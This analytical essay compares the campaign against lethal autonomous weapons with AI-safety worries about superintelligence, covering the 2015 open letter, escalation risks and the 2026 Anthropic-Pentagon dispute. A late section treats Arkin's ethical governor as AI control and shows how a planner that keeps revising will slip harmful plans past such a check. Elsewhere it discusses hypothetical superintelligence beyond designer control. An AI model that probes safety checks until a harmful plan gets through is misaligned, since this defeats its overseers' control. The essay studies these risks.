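In February 2013, two months before the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch emailed Stuart Russell to ask for his support. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. He had worked for more than a decade on verifying the nuclear test ban treaty, and he sat on Human Rights Watch's committee for Northern California. In his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls that he was puzzled by the email, which raised the possibility that robots would shoot children playing with toy guns. He replied that computer scientists could start with a code of conduct against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people, which he thought any normal person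 would accept.

Russell is also one of the best-known people to warn about superintelligence, and he began doing so in public at almost the same time. In his book *Human Compatible*, he says he gave his first public talk on the subject in 2013, at an art gallery in south London. In the spring of 2014, he published a newspaper article about it with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. These dates are too close together to show which danger he took seriously first. He already knew the argument about superintelligence, because the 2010 edition of his textbook discusses Good's intelligence explosion and cites Yudkowsky.

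But he does not seem to have taken up autonomous weapons because of superintelligence. The campaign approached him, through an organisation he already belonged to, with an argument about children and toy guns. He never mentions superintelligence in his essay on the subject, and he mentions Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, only to dismiss the idea that a conscious, malicious machine was ever the problem.

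### The open letter of 2015

Many more AI researchers joined the campaign through the Future of Life Institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded it in 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others to reduce the risks that advanced AI and other powerful technologies pose to humanity. In January 2015 the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, along with a research agenda that Russell helped to write. One passage of the agenda covered whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law and how to define autonomy if states banned them, citing Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*. By then, the weapons campaign had influenced what AI-safety researchers wrote.

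Later that month Stephen Goose, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, asked a large AI conference in Texas for help. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, Goose said that more than 270 scientists had signed a statement by ICRAC in favour of a ban. He thought the statement went further than the institute's letter, but he agreed with the letter's call for beneficial AI. He knew that his audience had "a deep belief" in what AI might do, and that many of them probably expected engineers to solve the technical problems. He therefore put the moral objection first and skipped most of the technical ones.

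In July, Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh announced a second open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, over six times as many scientists as had signed ICRAC's statement by January. More than 11,000 other people also signed. Russell later counted 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others.

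The signatories included Hawking, Tallinn and Elon Musk, who had all warned about superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, along with 21 of his staff. Lucy Suchman, who had signed the Berlin statement in 2010, also signed this letter.

The letter does not mention superintelligence. Its signatories thought autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and that a global arms race would follow if any major military power pressed ahead. Common Dreams (2015) quotes their prediction that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for warlords who want to kill a particular ethnic group. They borrowed from the older campaigners, taking Asaro's worry that robots lower the threshold for war and Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control", but left out Sharkey's argument about distinction and Sparrow's about responsibility. They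 added a reason of their own, that AI weapons might turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) for "swelling the ranks" of the existing movement. Bishop, who had told Hawking a few months earlier that he was afraid of the wrong thing, was now his ally.

### Weapons that work

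Russell spoke to the states in Geneva in April 2015 as an invited expert. He later concluded that the campaign's emphasis on accidental targeting had been a strategic mistake. Sharkey objected to the weapons because they could not tell civilians from soldiers, whereas Russell expected them to work and feared what people would do with them.

A weapon without a crew can be much smaller than a tank or an attack helicopter. Russell imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, which is enough to kill a person at close range. He thought a shipping container could hold a million of them. Together they would carry three tonnes of explosive, far less than one heavy bomber can drop, but each charge would be aimed at one person. An attacker with suitable software could kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group, and leave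 the buildings standing. The killing could also grow gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand, with no obvious point at which other countries would feel they had to act.

This argument depends on autonomy more than some of the earlier ones did. Asaro's worry about easier wars applied just as well to Predators with human crews. Autonomous weapons would let a few people commit a massacre with a million quadcopters. If the quadcopters were remotely operated, they would need a very large number of operators, and anyone who commands that many people can already commit a massacre.

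Mistakes also matter less in a weapon than in a self-driving car. Russell pointed out that the car must not make any, whereas a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, which can always send three. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time. But Russell was talking about failures to kill the target, while Sharkey was worried about robots killing shopkeepers by mistake, and sending three robots instead of one could only add to those deaths. Someone planning a massacre wouldn't care about them, so a weapon far too crude to pass Sharkey's test could still do what Russell feared. Better recognition would weaken Sharkey's objection but strengthen Russell's, because it would let the attacker choose the victims.

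Arkin and the American and British delegations argued that precise autonomous weapons would spare civilians. Russell replied that they were assuming armies would use the new weapons much as they already used drones. If a weapon killed half as many civilians per attack but its owners attacked four times as often, civilian deaths would double. The weapons might also be used by others with different aims.

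Russell hoped to appeal to governments' self-interest, since he doubted that morality alone would move them. His model was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. Biologists and chemists had warned the White House that such weapons would become a cheap means of mass killing, and President Nixon became convinced that the weapons would make the United States less secure. The comparison works well for small quadcopters but is less convincing for autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft, which armed forces expect to be useful in ordinary battles against one another. After his talk, Russell found he was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British.

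### *Slaughterbots*

Russell thought that *Terminator* pictures in the press were persuading people that autonomous weapons were science fiction. In 2017 he and a film company made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with money from the Future of Life Institute. In the film, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter to an audience, and unknown attackers use the quadcopters to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries.

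Russell presented the film in Geneva that November, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Kumar, 2017, *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*). Sharkey supported it in the press, telling Digital Trends that the campaign did not want to stifle AI or ban autonomous systems in general, whether civilian or military. The older group had therefore hosted a film about weapons that work perfectly, though Sharkey, its best-known roboticist, had spent ten years saying that they wouldn't. Picture editors gradually began to use stills from the film instead of pictures of Terminators, a change the campaigners had wanted for years.

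Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the arms dealer's speech was real, but the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence, called the film great propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban.

There are good reasons to doubt the scenario. Somebody has to manufacture huge numbers of quadcopters, bring them close to the victims because such small machines carry little power, and launch them before anyone can respond. Nets and fences may stop some of them. A supporter of a ban, writing in The Conversation, admitted that it might not keep the weapons from every terrorist, but argued that it would limit manufacture by governments and so reduce the stockpiles from which terrorists could get them. This helps only if governments are the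 main source, since a group that can buy hobby drones and copy the software doesn't need a stockpile.

In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They considered banning only weapons below a certain size and explosive charge. Such a ban had a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. A size limit would deal with the swarms that worried Russell, but not with Sharkey's concern that a tank might shoot the wrong people, or Altmann's that two navies' robots might start a war. Russell thought the limit would be better than nothing, but he disliked it because states would in effect be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

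### Faster than people can intervene

Altmann had warned since at least 2010 that armed robots might start a war by accident. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worked the warning out in detail. Frank Sauer, a specialist in international relations at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, was also a member of ICRAC. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

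1. Waiting for a person to approve each attack costs time, so an army that expects to meet faster weapons has a strong reason to leave the person out.
2. Rivals can soon do the same. Many of the parts are commercial products, and autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal.
3. In a political crisis, two states deploy swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, since a swarm that waits may not survive.
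4. One side's software makes a mistake, for example by taking a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, and attacks.
5. The other side's software responds, this time to a real attack. Nobody can foresee how the two programs will then affect each other, because the two armies could never have tested them together.
6. Before people have understood what is happening, the crisis has become a war, or a limited war has become a larger one.

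The last step could involve nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer thought swarms might attack missile submarines, or the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces rely on. Even the fear of such an attack would make a government more nervous in a crisis.

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, had already conceded much of the first step in March 2016. He said the United States would give machines lethal authority only where events move faster than humans can react, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate that authority.

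The best evidence for steps 4 and 5 comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed within minutes, in a crash in which high-speed trading programs played an essential part. Circuit breakers, rules under which an exchange suspends trading, stopped it from spreading. Two hostile armies have no comparable authority that can suspend the fighting. During the Cold War, the safeguard against false alarms from early-warning systems was the time officers had to check them. They had ten to thirty minutes before missiles would have landed, or hours in the case of bombers.

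A large swarm has more chances to make the first mistake. If each drone checks for an attack once a second and is wrong once in a million checks, a single drone would raise a false alarm about every twelve days, but two thousand of them would raise one about every eight minutes. Engineers would surely require several drones to agree before any of them fired. That would remove most random errors, but not errors with a shared cause, such as a glint of sunlight that every drone detects at once.

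The argument applies only when both sides have such weapons, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge. Step 4 also depends on how an army programs its swarm. The army could program it to retreat instead of shooting back, but might not if it expected to lose the swarm.

The Forge, an Australian military education site, mentions a more general objection, that these weapons do not escalate conflicts because they put fewer soldiers at risk. The objection has some merit. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would not be a proportionate response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The loss of a pilot would have been harder to forgive. But Trump had hours to decide, and Altmann and Sauer warn of situations in which nobody would have even minutes.

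No two armies have yet fought each other with autonomous swarms, so the argument is still a forecast. It would apply even if every weapon complied with the laws of war.

### Checking the forecasts against the record

In August 2009, Sharkey said that technology able to distinguish friend from foe reliably was at least 50 years away (Palmer, 2009, *Call for debate on killer robots*). Other estimates appeared much shorter. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel laureates said that armies could develop fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, and Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops".

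Sharkey was forecasting when a robot could tell whom it may attack, while the others were forecasting when a robot could attack on its own. He thought robots could already attack on their own, and on the same occasion pointed to the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar installations and dives into them without human intervention. The Harpy fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's forecast was therefore already out of date for weapons that attack radars, and makes sense only for weapons that attack people or operate in more confusing places.

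The first widely reported case of a drone hunting people comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones and other munitions in 2020 against retreating fighters, whom the drones "hunted down and remotely engaged". Russell cites this as evidence that fully autonomous weapons are a reality, and adds the word "autonomously" himself. The panel said that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they were working in that way in any particular attack, or that anyone died in one.

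The war in Ukraine has led to many more drones with some autonomy. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, calls the weapons used there "partially autonomous". Typically an operator picks a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would cut the radio link. Because a person chooses the target, such a drone is closer to a homing missile than to the LOCAAS. But in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets. This is a claim about an enemy's weapon, and again it concerns an ability rather than a documented attack.

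| Weapon | What is well established | What remains a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | It finds and attacks radars without an operator | – |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Its users attacked retreating fighters with it | That it chose those fighters by itself |
| Drones with automatic final guidance, Ukraine | Software steers them to a target that a person picked | – |
| V2U, Ukraine, 2025 | Russia has used the drone | That it has chosen and attacked targets by itself |

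Better proof that a weapon acted autonomously will be hard to get. Altmann and Sauer note that a remotely operated weapon and an autonomous one may differ only by a single checkbox in the control software. Investigators can't tell from wreckage whether the box was checked. An army's own records might show it, but armies rarely publish them.

Sharkey's forecast can't be confirmed before 2059, though someone could refute it earlier by building a robot that discriminates reliably. After 17 years, nobody has publicly shown that a robot can do this in a war among civilians. Fifty years looks too long for part of the task, since programs that recognise rifles, uniforms and vehicles have improved enormously since 2009. Working out why a child is carrying a rifle is harder, and the forecast may prove more accurate for that part. Whatever happened in Libya, people who said weapons able to attack by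 themselves were decades away were clearly wrong about the technology.

### Whether the weapons deserve priority

Effective altruists try to find where time and money will do the most good. Many of them give priority to dangers that could end humanity, and they disagree about whether autonomous weapons deserve much of their attention. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020 that people who worry about existential risk should care about these weapons. His main reasons were that swarms could become weapons of mass destruction, that autonomous weapons could make war between great powers more likely, and that how states handle these weapons will set a precedent for how they handle more powerful AI.

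For readers with those priorities, the first reason is the weakest. A swarm that killed a million people would be one of the worst crimes in history, but humanity would survive it. The second matters more, because a war between great powers could become nuclear, and even a small increase in the yearly chance of that would outweigh most other effects of the weapons. The strength of the second reason depends on the argument about escalation.

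The third reason ties the weapons most closely to superintelligence. If states learn to limit a dangerous use of AI while it is still fairly simple, they will have some practice when the stakes are higher. A sceptic can answer that failure also sets a precedent. States have held talks in Geneva for more than ten years and still have not agreed even to negotiate limits.

Sceptics also argue that one more donor or researcher may add little, because dozens of organisations and many governments already work on autonomous weapons, while far fewer people work on making highly capable AI systems safe. An AI-safety organisation that opposes the armed forces over weapons may also lose the goodwill of governments whose help it will need later. How much an extra person would add depends on what they would do. Another campaigner in Geneva may change nothing, but someone who worked out how to verify that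 a human approved an attack would help with a problem that has blocked agreement since 2010.

### The limits that AI developers set in 2026

Until 2026 the dispute over autonomous weapons was mostly between campaigners and states. That year the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, came into dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic. Anthropic, an AI company whose founders were worried about the dangers of advanced AI, had provided its Claude models for classified military networks. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new policy in a speech, saying "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

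Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the department's terms on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He also wrote that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist. He did not call for a ban, and had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

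Although Amodei has often warned about extremely powerful AI, his argument here was close to Sharkey's, that the machines are not good enough. His conclusion was closer to Arkin's, since he would wait until they are better. Neither Russell nor the Berlin signatories would accept that, because greater reliability would not address a fear of mass killing or a principle that machines must never decide. Some effective altruists thought Anthropic's critics were oversimplifying. In the forum discussion of *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), one commenter found it frustrating that the critics often ignored the hard tradeoffs the company faced.

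Hegseth had set a deadline of five o'clock the next day. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines, one of which was that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the department can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and that the company does not put them on devices in the field, where they might be used in autonomous lethal weapons. Cloud-only access would keep a model from controlling a drone that has lost its radio link, but it would not by itself prevent a model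 in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to drones that are still connected. To prevent that, OpenAI has to rely on the contract and its own monitoring.

The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the current law on these weapons would continue to apply under the agreement even if the law later changed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, examined the published wording and concluded that this appears to be incorrect. If they are right, a future government could loosen the limit on autonomous weapons by changing the rules the contract refers to.

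Anthropic sued, and has so far won one case and lost one. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising its views on the use of AI (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to block tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

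The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not extend to the rest of the government. Neither court had to decide whether armies should have autonomous weapons. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, and said that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

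## Whether the two concerns are the same

A reliable machine would remove Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons and most of Sharkey's, but it would strengthen Asaro's. The campaigners' arguments thus depend on different facts about machines, and we can compare each of them with the argument about superintelligence by asking two questions:

1. Would the worry remain if the machine were perfectly competent and obedient?
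2. Would the worry remain if machines never surpassed human intelligence?

A competent machine, in this sense, makes no mistakes about what it sees or what its actions will cause. An obedient one does what the people in charge of it intend, which may differ from what they literally told it to do. (Bostrom's paperclip machine carries out its instruction to the letter, so without this qualification it would count as obedient.)

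If one worry would disappear under some condition and another would remain, they are different worries. But two worries that would both remain aren't necessarily the same. For example, concern about autonomous weapons and a fear of burglars would both remain if machines never surpassed people.

### The argument from dignity

Some campaigners object to autonomous weapons on behalf of the person who dies, even if he is an enemy soldier and the law allows the attack. Asaro developed a version of this argument in a 2012 article on banning the weapons, and Christof Heyns took another to the United Nations in 2013. It runs roughly as follows:

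1. Every human life has a value that other people must take seriously, including the life of an enemy.
2. Taking it seriously, when the question is whether to kill someone, requires an understanding of what his death would mean and the ability to decide against it.
3. A machine has no such understanding. It compares data from its sensors with a description of a target and fires if they match.
4. So a machine that selects and kills a person wrongs him, because nobody has treated his life as something of value.

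Asaro put the point in terms of human rights. He thought a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has judged it necessary, and that a machine can't make this judgement, no matter how accurate it is.

An obvious objection to step 2 is that it condemns much of ordinary warfare. An artillery crew that fires at a point on a map doesn't think about the people there. A campaigner can answer that somebody could have thought about them, but the commander who launches an autonomous weapon could also have thought about the people it would hit. If the robot is only a tool, the commander is the one who owes the enemy respect, and he might show it by choosing the weapon least likely to cause needless harm.

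The person in danger might also see things differently. Suppose a villager has a 2 per cent chance of dying if soldiers attack his village and a 1 per cent chance if robots do. He would probably choose the robots. Defenders of the argument can reply that people may have a right even if they would be willing to trade it away, as with the right not to be a slave. That is a respectable position, but in a case like this it means accepting more deaths so that people are not killed by robots.

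### What the two questions show

| Worry | Would it remain if the machine were perfectly competent and obedient? | Would it remain if machines never surpassed people? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | No | Yes |
| Responsibility gap | Mostly not | Yes, if machines came close to human abilities |
| Lower threshold for war | Yes, and it would grow | Yes |
| Unintended escalation | Partly | Yes |
| Human dignity | Yes | Yes |
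| Mass killing | Yes, and it would grow | Yes |
| Superintelligence with the wrong goal | No | No, with a reservation |

If machines never surpassed people, the worry about superintelligence would mostly disappear, but all six worries about weapons would remain. The campaigners' arguments differ on obedience.

The answer "no" for distinction assumes that the people in charge want to spare civilians. If they want to kill civilians, a competent machine will help them do it, and the worry becomes the one about mass killing. People also disagree about who counts as a civilian, for example whether a farmer who stores rifles for insurgents does, and even a perfect machine could only apply somebody's answer to that question.

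Sparrow's aircraft disobeys its commander when it bombs prisoners. If a machine does only what its commander intends, we can usually hold him responsible for the result. But a commander might order a very capable machine to hold a valley, and the machine would then make thousands of choices he had never considered. If he never formed a view about whether to shell a mill there, there may be no intention for the machine to follow, and it's unclear whether he is to blame for the miller's death. This is why the table entry is "mostly not". Sparrow's responsibility gap also requires a machine with something like genuine intelligence, though it needn't be smarter than a person.

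Escalation is the most doubtful entry. Perfect sensors would prevent wars that begin with a false alarm, such as a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket. But suppose two governments both want peace, each would still rather strike first than be struck, and their swarms meet at sea. Each swarm correctly detects that the other could destroy it within a second. Firing first may then be what its government would want, so a war could start without any machine making a mistake. How often this would happen depends on how large the advantage of striking first is, which was already the central problem of nuclear strategy in the 1950s.

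In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues came close to applying both questions to the threshold for war. They assumed that autonomous weapons would comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does, and their argument doesn't require superhuman AI. They still concluded that wars would become more frequent, and that the danger would grow as the weapons improved. Their reasoning is sound, but they don't estimate how many extra wars there would be. A reader who thinks leaders mostly go to war for reasons unrelated to casualties will expect few extra wars.

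With mass killing, the danger is that the machines would obey. Soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in a massacre, but a perfectly obedient machine would never refuse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that robot armies could threaten representative government at home. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and perfectly obedient robots would remove that worry.

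The last row combines two conditions, obedience and a ceiling at the human level. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes the distinctive fear of AI safety as "an arbitrarily capable intelligent agent beyond designer control". Obedience would put the agent back under control, and the ceiling would limit what it could do. The reservation is about the ceiling, because a machine equal to a person might surpass one in practice, as Gubrud argued. A million copies of a good engineer, working day and night, might achieve things no human organisation could, and whether they would count as surpassing human intelligence is partly a matter of definition.

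Distinction and superintelligence are both marked "no" in the obedience column because in each case the machine does something its owners didn't want, but the causes are nearly opposite. Sharkey's robot shoots the child because it can't tell that she is holding an ice cream. Bostrom's machine would know that, and would know that its makers would want her to live, but it would still use her for materials. Better recognition would solve Sharkey's problem but not Bostrom's.

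### Which remedy helps with which worry

If every state obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons, it would address most of the worries in the table, though remotely operated drones would still make wars easier to start. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

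Cheating would undermine a ban on autonomous weapons less than a ban on superintelligence. A treaty that prevented nine out of ten autonomous weapons would probably prevent a good deal of killing. But if Yudkowsky is right, a single laboratory that built a superintelligence could still cause the catastrophe, even if nine others refrained.

Rules for the two concerns would also apply to different people and machines. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that rules for civilian AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, tend to exclude military uses explicitly. Limits on powerful computer chips would do little to restrict autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the V-Bat, an advanced American drone, flies autonomously using a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export restrictions at the time began at 4,800 trillion. So a treaty that limited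 very large computers could make superintelligence harder to build without affecting drone swarms.

Human control, the campaign's main demand, directly addresses dignity and responsibility if the person really decides. It also slows escalation, and it makes a massacre harder because the attacker needs many operators. But it does little to discourage leaders from starting a war, since an operator in a bunker at home could satisfy the Berlin principle without giving them any more reason to hesitate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want armies to send soldiers into battle alongside the machines. This proposal follows from their argument, but it requires a government to keep its own soldiers in danger when it could protect them, and few governments would explain that to the soldiers' families.

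Human control is also where the campaigners' research comes closest to that of people who fear superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 paper with Amodei as its first author, set out five technical problems. One of them, as listed in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), is scalable oversight, roughly the problem of supervising a system that does more than people can check. An operator with eight seconds for each target already has this problem, which an army can solve by slowing down. But more time may not help if the machine understands the situation much better than its supervisor, who could study its plan for a month and still not see what was wrong with it.

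A rule-based check such as Arkin's governor mainly addresses distinction and proportionality. It does not affect whether a government starts a war, and an army that wants to commit a massacre can remove it.

If alignment research fully succeeded, machines would do what their users intend. That would remove the classic worry about superintelligence and much of the worry about whether weapons can tell civilians from combatants. But it would make mass killing easier, because a murderer's quadcopters would do exactly what he wanted. Russell works on alignment and also campaigns against autonomous weapons, which makes sense only if they are separate problems.

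One response is to build systems that refuse some of their users' orders. Arkin wanted this for robots, and Anthropic builds such restrictions into Claude. But an army may not want a weapon that can refuse, and a similar worry helped the Pentagon win its case against Anthropic in Washington.

### Whether the governor was an early attempt at alignment

Arkin's governor resembles alignment because its purpose was to make a machine act as people think it should. But it works on a different part of the machine. Let *V*(*a*) measure how good an action *a* is by the standards of the people concerned, and let *U*(*a*) be the score that the robot's controller tries to maximise. Alignment researchers try to make *U* agree with *V*, so that the robot wants the right thing. Arkin left *U* alone. His robot chooses

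the action *a* in *P* with the highest *U*(*a*),

where *P* is the set of actions that the governor permits. If *P* contains nothing harmful, *U* can be anything at all and the robot will still do no harm. In the simulations, *U* was in fact terrible, since the controller attacked every enemy it recognised.

The design is therefore only as good as *P*, and a harmful action that gets into *P* by mistake matters more as the planner improves. Suppose the governor wrongly permits one harmful plan in a hundred. If a controller proposes a single harmful plan and gives up when the governor blocks it, the plan gets through 1 per cent of the time. If a planner keeps revising, and each attempt has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of *k* harmful plans gets through is

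1 − 0.99^*k*

which is about 63 per cent for 100 plans and more than 99 per cent for 500. The planner needs no malice for this to happen. It only has to keep looking for a way to complete its mission, and Arkin's governor helps it by reporting which rule blocked the last attempt.

*Mind the Gap!* separates alignment, which concerns a system's objectives, from "AI control", which means constraining harmful behaviour. The governor belongs with control under this division, but the fit is imperfect because Arkin's team assumed a controller that would not try to get round its restrictions. Researchers in AI control usually assume that the system may try, and they test the restrictions against systems that do.

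Arkin also assumed in his demonstrations that the robot would perceive its surroundings correctly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats a version of this as an open research problem. A system trained on one set of examples may fail when conditions change, as a detector trained on daylight pictures may fail at dusk. Giving the robot the right goals wouldn't solve this either, because a robot designed to spare civilians could still kill a plumber if it mistook his pipe for a rocket launcher.

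Arkin could start from an agreed list of what a robot must not do, because states had already written down the laws of war. Alignment researchers have no such list for everything a superintelligence might do. Sharkey objected that even Arkin's list relies on common sense. Their dispute about the word "civilian" was closer to alignment than Arkin's governor was, because it concerned how to turn what people mean into something a machine can follow.

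### Near-term and long-term worries

Scholars who compare worries about AI often sort them by whether they concern near-term or long-term AI. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called people who favor attention to existing and near-future AI "presentists" and those who favor attention to radically transformative AI "futurists". He wanted the two groups to stop arguing, and said both could support professional norms that encourage AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, technical research that makes any AI system safer, and policies that bring people who understand AI into government. He had argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2016 that nobody had to choose between addressing the two kinds of danger, because some measures would reduce both.

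Baum's example of a presentist concerned with military uses is Arkin. Baum does not mention ICRAC or the treaty campaign, although he was writing several years after the campaign began, and the campaigners don't fit his division well. He describes presentists as practical people who work on actual systems and avoid speculation. Sharkey seems to fit this description, but Altmann tried to forecast weapons twenty years ahead because preventive arms control requires speculation, and Sparrow wrote his best-known article about a machine he doubted anyone would soon build.

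Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, explain why labels such as "near-term" and "long-term" fail. They found that writers use these labels for four different things, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. They themselves list autonomous weapons among the standard examples of near-term issues, citing Asaro's 2012 article, but do not otherwise discuss the campaigners.

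Their four dimensions describe the weapons better than the label "near-term" does. A war between two swarms of fairly simple machines could kill hundreds of millions of people if it became nuclear. That risk is near-term in capability, uncertain, and about as extreme as anything short of extinction. A robot that shoots a shopkeeper need not be any more capable, but its effects are immediate, much more certain, and limited to one street. Calling both "near-term" hides the difference between Sharkey's worry and Altmann's.

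Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people working on near-term and long-term concerns need each other. Today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect what happens with far more advanced AI, and people who work on present problems could use the long-term researchers' forecasts. Their abstract gives privacy and algorithmic bias as examples of present problems, not weapons. The Geneva talks would have been a good example of how present work could affect later AI, since diplomats there are slowly learning to negotiate about machines that act on their own.

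*Bridging the Gap* (2021) makes a more modest proposal. It recommends what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy and leave aside their different reasons for it. The 2015 open letter, which both Hawking and Suchman signed, worked this way. Their signatures are evidence that the two groups could cooperate, but not that they had the same fears.

### How much "AI safety" covers

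Whether the campaigners were doing AI safety depends on what the term means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition that includes any research project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this definition, ICRAC was an AI-safety organisation from its founding. The paper contrasts this with the "Catastrophic Conception", a definition common in the field, which covers only or mainly catastrophic harms from future systems. By that definition, Altmann might qualify, but Sharkey mostly would not.

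Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, favour a broad view of AI safety. They argue that tying it to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach it in other ways, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance from people who don't believe the predictions. To find out what the research was about, they searched two databases in November 2023, added papers from the citations of 11 influential works, and narrowed about 2,800 candidates to 383 papers.

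They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning that a system fails on blurred, mislabelled or unusual data. A detector that mistakes a pipe for a rocket launcher would fall in or near this type. The least common was undesirable behaviour. Their leading examples of it are a paper on machines that accept correction and another on machines that can rewrite their own code, both concerns Yudkowsky would recognise. By their count, ordinary safety research looks more like Sharkey's worry than like worry about an intelligence explosion.

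The count has a bias that they partly acknowledge. They left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of superintelligence happens, and their search terms included "robust", which engineers use constantly in papers about noisy data. They also excluded papers about a single domain that had no wider lessons, which would probably remove many technical papers on weapons.

Even a broad definition leaves a gap, because most of the eight types are ways a system can fail, while the easier wars Asaro warns about and the massacres Russell warns about would happen when the system works. A shared name also wouldn't make the concerns the same, just as designing brakes and campaigning against drunk driving are different work even though both are part of road safety.

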